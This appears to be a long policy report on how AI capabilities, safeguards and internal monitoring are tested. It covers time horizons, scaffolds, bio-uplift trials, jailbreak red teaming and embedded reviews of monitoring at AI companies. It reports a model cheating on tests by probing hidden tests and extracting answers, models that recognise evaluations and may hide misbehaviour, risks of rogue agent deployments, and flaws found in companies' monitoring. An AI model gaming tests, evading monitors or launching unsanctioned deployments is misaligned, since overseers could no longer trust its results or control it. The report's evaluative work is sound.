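METR measures an AI model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, METR uses over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

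In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

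METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails four times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 3 in 10 (30%) if cheating counts as failure, 3 in 7 (43%) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 6 in 10 (60%) if cheating counts as success. The task falls within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

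The longest estimates also rely on extrapolation. If a model still succeeds more than 50% of the time on the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them to find the horizon, and a small change in its slope then has a large effect on the estimate. Discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

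Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates the model's skill at software work, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes overstates that skill, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have written it. For an inspector worried about hacking, though, finding the hidden answer is evidence of a different and possibly more dangerous skill. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have given a clearer result with other instructions.

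METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more precise, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, while the choice of scoring rule alone changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol about 24-fold.

Even so, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is reasonable evidence, but an inspector who checked only the time-horizon test would have missed the basis for the decision.

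### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

The scaffold made an even more visible difference in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold.

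The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The higher one came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

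| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

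Every setting scored above 96% with OpenAI's features, but none scored above 63% on the standard harness, even though each run there cost more than the matching run with the features. The most expensive run, at almost $50,000, scored 35.2%, so spending alone would not have shown what the model could do.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the higher score spread. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score, but part of the gap in the headlines came from the change of harness. OpenAI had described this effect for Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retained reasoning and compressed long conversations.

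Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the other harness to see how a model performs with its maker's own tools. It now reports both scores and labels them. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but the choice of harness also matters in tests that do. Someone planning harm would use whichever harness worked best, so a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should rely on the highest score it can get from the model.

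### From test scores to the laboratory bench

Better elicitation can show more reliably what a model knows, but whether that knowledge helps someone do harm also depends on whether the person can carry out the work. Models had already outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory biology when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of how LLM assistance affects novices' laboratory work.

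Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques.

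The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus of a type widely used in gene therapy and measured RNA. The main outcome was whether participants completed the middle three tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could well be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that AI fails to help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from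 about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

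Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between written tests and bench work. Benchmarks often use questions written by experts, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants may also have used the models less effectively than a skilled user would, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

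Neither a high score on a virology test nor a low completion rate in a trial shows whether a novice could make a virus with a model's help. The trial by Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. But it also used models from mid-2025 without specialised tools, and someone with a newer model and better tools might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

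Trials like this are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, the developers had released newer models. A company that releases a model every few weeks cannot run an eight-week trial on each one, so it has to infer the risk from faster tests and from earlier models.

### How Anthropic graded Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains an example of such an inference. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones.

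Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it already treated as having CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. The CB-2 threshold requires that a model could replace scarce human experts, and Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could do so. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards that it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

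The conclusion about Opus 5.5 can be no more reliable than the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic based largely on assessments by a few human experts. In July, Anthropic had graded Claude Opus 5 in a similar way, by comparing it with the earlier Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, found the approach sensible, reasoning that a model about as capable as its predecessor should get the same grades.

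Comparing a new model with the previous one works well for a single release but can mislead over many. If each model were 10% better than the one before, every comparison would show a modest difference, but after five releases the latest model would be about 1.6 times as good as the first (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6). Anthropic also runs a full set of tests on each new model, which reduces this risk. An inspector could reduce it further by asking for each new model to be compared with one fixed, older model as well as with the previous one.

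The argument from weaknesses has a gap too. If a model must fully replace a world-leading specialist to cross the threshold, one lasting weakness is enough to keep it below. But a well-funded team might need only one person to make up for that weakness, instead of the several experts it would need without the model. Whether that would count as crossing CB-2 depends on the threshold's wording, which Anthropic has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, the earlier text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and version 3.3 of the policy changed this to standing in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the same test results might meet the older wording and not the newer one.

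Anthropic's tests may also have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. In one test of designing RNA sequences, people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.1, a million tokens cost about $50, far less than several hours of a specialist's time. The UK AI Security Institute's results for cyberattacks suggest that a larger token budget might have helped. Testing the model at several budgets would show whether it does for RNA design.

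An outsider could rerun some parts of the classification and not others:

| Part of the classification | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of Opus 5.5 | Run public biology benchmarks on the released model, though its safeguards may block answers; rerun Anthropic's own tests only with its cooperation |
| Comparison with Mythos 5.1 | Repeat it only with access to Mythos 5.1, which is not on general release |
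| Experts' judgements of the model's help | Ask other experts, who might disagree |
| The choice of disqualifying weaknesses | Review the reasons, but there is no test to rerun |
| The match between the findings and the threshold | Compare the two texts |

An inspector's access to the model would make a large difference to what they could test. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, reports in *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that biology research organisations have to pass a verification programme before they can use the model without restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. In the summary of its system card, however, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding on AI research but mentions none for chemical and biological weapons. The CB-2 decision therefore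 most needs outside confirmation, because it depends heavily on expert judgement.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, but it may not if it recognises that it is being tested. It might behave better than usual, which would make a test of its conduct unreliable, or perform below its ability, which would make a test of its abilities unreliable. The sandbagging experiments suggest that extra training can help with the second problem, but the first has no comparable remedy.

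According to Exame, Anthropic cautioned that Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect that it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict. The company also said that nobody yet knows how to build tests that catch every flaw before release. Among the limitations in its August Risk Report, Anthropic notes that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than it believes.

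METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR still took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

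### Classifying upwards when a test is unclear

Developers can deal well with much of this uncertainty by treating a model as having any dangerous ability that tests cannot rule out, and applying the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra's cyber ability in August 2026.

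A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible even after a model fails a test. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability, and that the test would miss it 40% of the time. Suppose also that the test never finds an ability that isn't there. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

If missing a dangerous ability would be more than about 22 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, the developer should still assign the higher safety level. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is probably much higher. The rule also makes an inspector's job easier, because she can check that the developer could not rule out the ability and that the safeguards are in place, without having to decide whether the model has the ability.

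Caution has drawbacks, some of which affect users. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works on reducing false alarms, so its classifiers currently block more legitimate work than they need to. The drawbacks also grow at higher thresholds. If the next level requires safeguards that a developer cannot yet build, classifying a model upwards may mean delaying or withdrawing a product, which gives the developer a strong reason to find that the model is below the threshold.

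Anthropic applied the precaution unevenly to chemical and biological weapons. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that the model falls short of CB-2 by comparing it with another model, which it had graded largely on experts' assessments. A strict version of the rule would treat any model that the tests cannot clear as above the threshold, and Anthropic has not committed to that. An inspector could ask Anthropic to state in advance how much doubt would change the grade.

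A model's grade does not fully determine its safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biological classifiers than Fable 5, although it treated both models as on the same side of each threshold. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 was weaker in some respects, such as judging the scope of a task. That may be a good reason, but an inspector who knows only a model's grade still has to ask which protections apply to it.

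## Testing AI safeguards by attacking them

An inspector who knows which protections apply to a model still has to find out whether they would stop someone determined to get past them. Developers and governments test this by red teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard with the developer's permission. Skilled testers usually succeed in the end, so the useful results are how long they took, how skilled they were, and how much of the model's ability they gained access to.

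### The layers, and what a customer can see

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the protections of a hypothetical developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, lists similar measures and their weaknesses. Together they give five layers, and an ordinary customer can see some of them much better than others:

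| Layer | What it does | A known weakness | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests | Jailbreaks can get past it, and further training can undo it | Refusals |
| Filters | Screen prompts and answers, and block some of them | They may also block legitimate scientific questions | Blocked replies |
| Account checks | Limit access by identity, location or profession | Reliable checks are complex and can shut out honest users | The sign-up process |
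| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations | Abuse is hard to tell from normal research without intruding on privacy | Almost nothing |
| Response | Warns or bans users, reports some to the police, and repairs weaknesses | It acts only on what the other layers or outsiders notice | Action against her own account |

Not every company has all five. In July 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum mentioned refusal training and automated screening of prompts and answers in its published safety framework. Only some mentioned monitoring for abuse over time, and the forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

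When a request fails, the customer often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. An inspector with an ordinary account therefore measures the combined effect of several layers of safeguards. She learns about monitoring only if it catches her, and she sees nothing of how a company monitors the models its own staff use. To check how the company monitors customers, she would need its logs or a drill. For example, she could use a test account to imitate a suspicious user, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to suspend it.

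### Setting up a test

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute recommended a five-step process to developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* give the steps as follows:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks".
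2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous people off the system, and others keep the first two kinds working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, including from red teams, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

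The institute lets the developer decide how strong the safeguards must be. A developer could set itself an easy requirement and still follow all five steps, so an inspector should read the first step most carefully.

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, show how a developer might quantify this process. They consider a novice attacker who works alone, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of dangerous requests that such a person would need answered. Red teamers with at least the same resources then try to get the answers from the protected model. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. This produces a curve for each red teamer showing how many requests she had gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work.

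Account bans complicate the measurement, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add time to their scores for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. Suppose a tester fulfils the requests after 20 hours and would have lost six accounts. If each new account takes five hours to obtain, the developer would record 20 + 6 × 5 = 50 hours.

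Whether 50 hours is enough depends on what the attacker gains. If the model would save a novice 200 hours of work, she still saves 150 hours after getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose a model that compares the risk with and without the AI assistant, based on how long a harmful project takes and how long people would persist with it. Much of the input is expert opinion, because there is no good data on how long people planning mass murder would persist. In their example, the developer doesn't release the assistant if the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk can cross the threshold. The example allows a month for this, which Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary figure.

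### What counts as defeating a safeguard

Most published trials look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests, because it would help an attacker throughout a project. Testers define "many" differently. Anthropic required one method to produce detailed answers to every question on its list. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, counts a method as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

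Willison (2025), a software blogger, was disappointed with Anthropic's criterion because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is reasonable, particularly if a single answer could supply the information an attacker lacks. Reports should give the number of questions answered as well as the number of universal jailbreaks.

A jailbreak can also get a model to answer but make its answers worse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a Claude model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, when guessing would score about 25%. Counting compliant answers without checking their quality would therefore overstate the danger of some attacks. Other jailbreaks weakened the model less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that preserve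 more of its ability.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published three large trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run to be a realistic product.

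Anthropic then opened a demonstration with eight questions to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants answered all eight questions, none before the sixth day. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The test was harder on the safeguards than real use because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer counted and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. But participants averaged only about 11 hours each, while a serious attacker might work for months.

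*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a newer system for which more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand. That rate doesn't estimate a customer's chance of success, because the attempts were neither independent nor typical of real attacks. The trial is good evidence that the new system is harder to defeat than Anthropic's earlier ones, since the paper compares them by how often testers found a vulnerability and how soon they found the first. It is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

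### What independent testers found

The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had tested, though the time they needed has changed a great deal. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the model to answer questions on biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

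This comparison covers only two models, which the institute does not name, and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences. Across the models in a public competition, ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not reliably better protected.

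In the spring of 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so only OpenAI could vouch for the fix. In a containment laboratory, by contrast, a technician who patches a HEPA filter scans it again before anyone relies on it.

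Informal follow-up seems to be common. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, quotes Davies as saying that companies try to fix what the institute finds and "report something back". The fixes probably improve the safeguards, but a company's report is weaker evidence than a second attack by the people who broke in the first time.

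In July 2026 FAR.AI published the widest comparison between companies so far. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques automatically, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each of four models. It then estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

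| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found by expert-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per combination tried as random search did on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two models withstood the known techniques used against them, but FAR.AI held some attacks back and says that its result does not certify any model as secure. The result is compatible with the institute's finding that experts eventually break every system, because those experts may invent new methods.

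### Why this is unlike testing a filter

One of Anthropic's tests resembles a HEPA filter test, in which a technician measures oil mist on both sides of the filter. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine and tried them on Claude with and without the 2025 classifiers. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the prompts that would otherwise have worked (1 − 4.4/86). An inspector with the same prompts and the same software version could repeat the test and expect a similar result.

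But the inspector would have nothing to compare the figure with. A HEPA filter must stop 99.97% of the mist, but nobody has agreed on a corresponding number for a classifier or a minimum number of hours for a red team. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. The nearest thing to a pass mark is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any advanced model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. Failing it means a model has a known weakness that can be repaired. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor, and a model that meets it may still have weaknesses of other kinds.

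Results from a fixed set of prompts are also weak evidence of how safeguards will perform against attackers who adapt, such as the participants who beat the public demonstration after five days.

Unlike a HEPA filter, a classifier also has a strictness setting that the developer can change at any time. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless questions and adds about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic therefore has less reason to loosen the setting, but an inspector would still need to record the setting.

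### Which version would the inspector certify?

A biosafety cabinet has a serial number, and its certificate applies to that cabinet. An AI safeguard consists of a model, several filters, their settings, and rules about which customers get which protections. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A certificate for that safeguard would last only a day if it lapsed with every change, and would soon describe software no longer in use if it did not.

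BSL-3 laboratories face a small version of this problem, since they must repeat their fan-failure tests after changing the program that runs the ventilation, though they rarely change it. An AI developer could store every attack that has ever worked and rerun them all after each update. An inspector could confirm that the developer does this and that no old weakness has returned. These tests would catch a repair that had stopped working, but they would not show whether the update had created a new weakness.

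Customers may also get different versions of the model on the same day, since Anthropic lifts some restrictions for trusted users and verified biology organisations. The AI Security Institute warns that access with fewer filters, or permission to train the model further, can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A certificate for the public version would not cover this kind of access. Protection would depend mostly on vetting these customers and monitoring what they do with the model, so the inspector would need to examine how the company chose them and how closely it watches them.

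Government tests of a model's abilities often use yet another version of it. The institute announced in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the versions the institute tested lacked the public versions' cyber guardrails. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the simulated network had no human defenders. Readers can't tell from these results whether a paying customer could do the same, because that depends on how well the public version's safeguards hold up when someone attacks them.

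Repeating a test is difficult even with the company's help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure. It also notes that models vary from run to run. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute never meant its tests to label a system "safe" or "unsafe".

### Rating a safeguard like a safe

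A defender of red teaming could reply that any safe will open eventually too. Testing laboratories therefore rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with specified tools, and buyers choose a rating longer than their guards take to arrive. Safeguards could be rated in the same way by the hours of expert work needed to defeat them, and the comparison holds up quite well in some respects. The difference between the institute's 10 minutes and seven hours is far larger than its testers' luck is likely to explain. Such ratings also help a company plan. If its staff can spot and ban an attacker within two hours, safeguards that take seven hours to defeat give them time to act, provided that the attempts set off an alarm.

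The rating depends heavily on who does the testing. Anthropic's public participants put in about 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak, while the institute's experts needed about seven hours against a different system. A crowd of mostly occasional testers repeats the same early attempts, while experts already know what has worked before, so the ratio of hours doesn't show how much stronger one system's safeguards were. The figures are most useful when the same team tests successive versions in the same way. FAR.AI's dollar figures likewise describe its own tools, not the black-market price of a jailbreak.

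New tools can make a rating out of date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). A rating measured in expert hours means less once a computer can do part of the expert's work. Ratings for physical safes also go out of date, but new drills appear less often than new AI models.

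The comparison with safes is weakest on copying, because a burglar who opens one safe still has to open the next, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online. If 1,000 people use a method that took an expert seven hours to find, the effort averages about 25 seconds per person. A rating for an AI safeguard therefore needs a second number, the time between the discovery of a jailbreak and its repair. A developer can repair every customer's copy at once, which a safe manufacturer can't do. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that pays for reported jailbreaks and even buys them on black markets, so that it hears of them early. An inspector could measure the repair time from the company's records by comparing the date of each report with the date of the fix.

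None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An inspector could identify an open-weight model exactly from its hash, but the person running it could still remove its safeguards at any time.

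An attacker who fails against Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 instead, which FAR.AI's method broke for $58. One company's highly rated safeguards therefore protect the public only from abilities that weaker or unprotected models lack. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still give governments and companies time to prepare. In mid-2026, it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that even a safeguard nobody defeats may keep a given cyber ability out of general reach for only about half a year.

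## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

Anyone with an account can attack the safeguards on a released model, but only the developer can show an outsider the models it keeps for its own use, or how it monitors them. Until 2026, companies mostly gave outside testers early access to a model they were about to release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training) since the launch of GPT-4. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that such testers usually accessed the model through a software interface and learned little about the company's systems and practices. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to some of its systems,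 records and staff.

### What METR could check at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wanted to know how easily these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

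Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

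METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

Some of this evidence came from METR's own tests and some from the companies:

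| Subject | What METR tested | What METR took from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' abilities | The internal models that the companies shared, and public models | Further information on abilities, and the assurance that these were the strongest models |
| Monitoring of the agents | Part of Anthropic's system | Accounts of internal use and monitoring at all four companies |
| The pace of progress | No direct test of the internal trends | Trends that the companies reported |

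Testing a model cannot show whether the company has a stronger one. METR had to rely on each company's word for that, much as an inspector who counts the vials in one freezer relies on laboratory staff to disclose any other freezers.

At Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. Anthropic could not have told METR about these vulnerabilities, however honestly it answered. Google, Meta and OpenAI may also have had weaknesses they did not know about, which is a reason to be careful with what they told METR. In the spring of 2026, no outside reviewer had attacked these three companies' monitoring from within.

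METR had better publication terms than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its reports for a company's approval. This time the companies saw the public report a week in advance and could only comment. But until a company approved the first non-public fact for release, it could have left the project without METR telling anyone.

Silent exits can make the companies that remain look safer than companies in general. Suppose 80 companies take part, 20 have a serious problem, and half of those 20 withdraw when they see METR's private findings. Of the 70 that remain, 10 have a serious problem, so the rate in the published sample is one in seven instead of one in four. With only four companies in the report, a single silent exit would matter a good deal. However, all four stayed in despite METR's unflattering conclusion, which is some evidence against a strong effect here.

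The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement. Readers cannot check METR's assurance that nothing else important is missing.

METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which led it to offer the silent exit and to challenge relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report does not show whose monitoring was weakest.

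### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" while his company was under pressure over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research had already reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring that July and August and found weaknesses. It adds that OpenAI says it has fixed them, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

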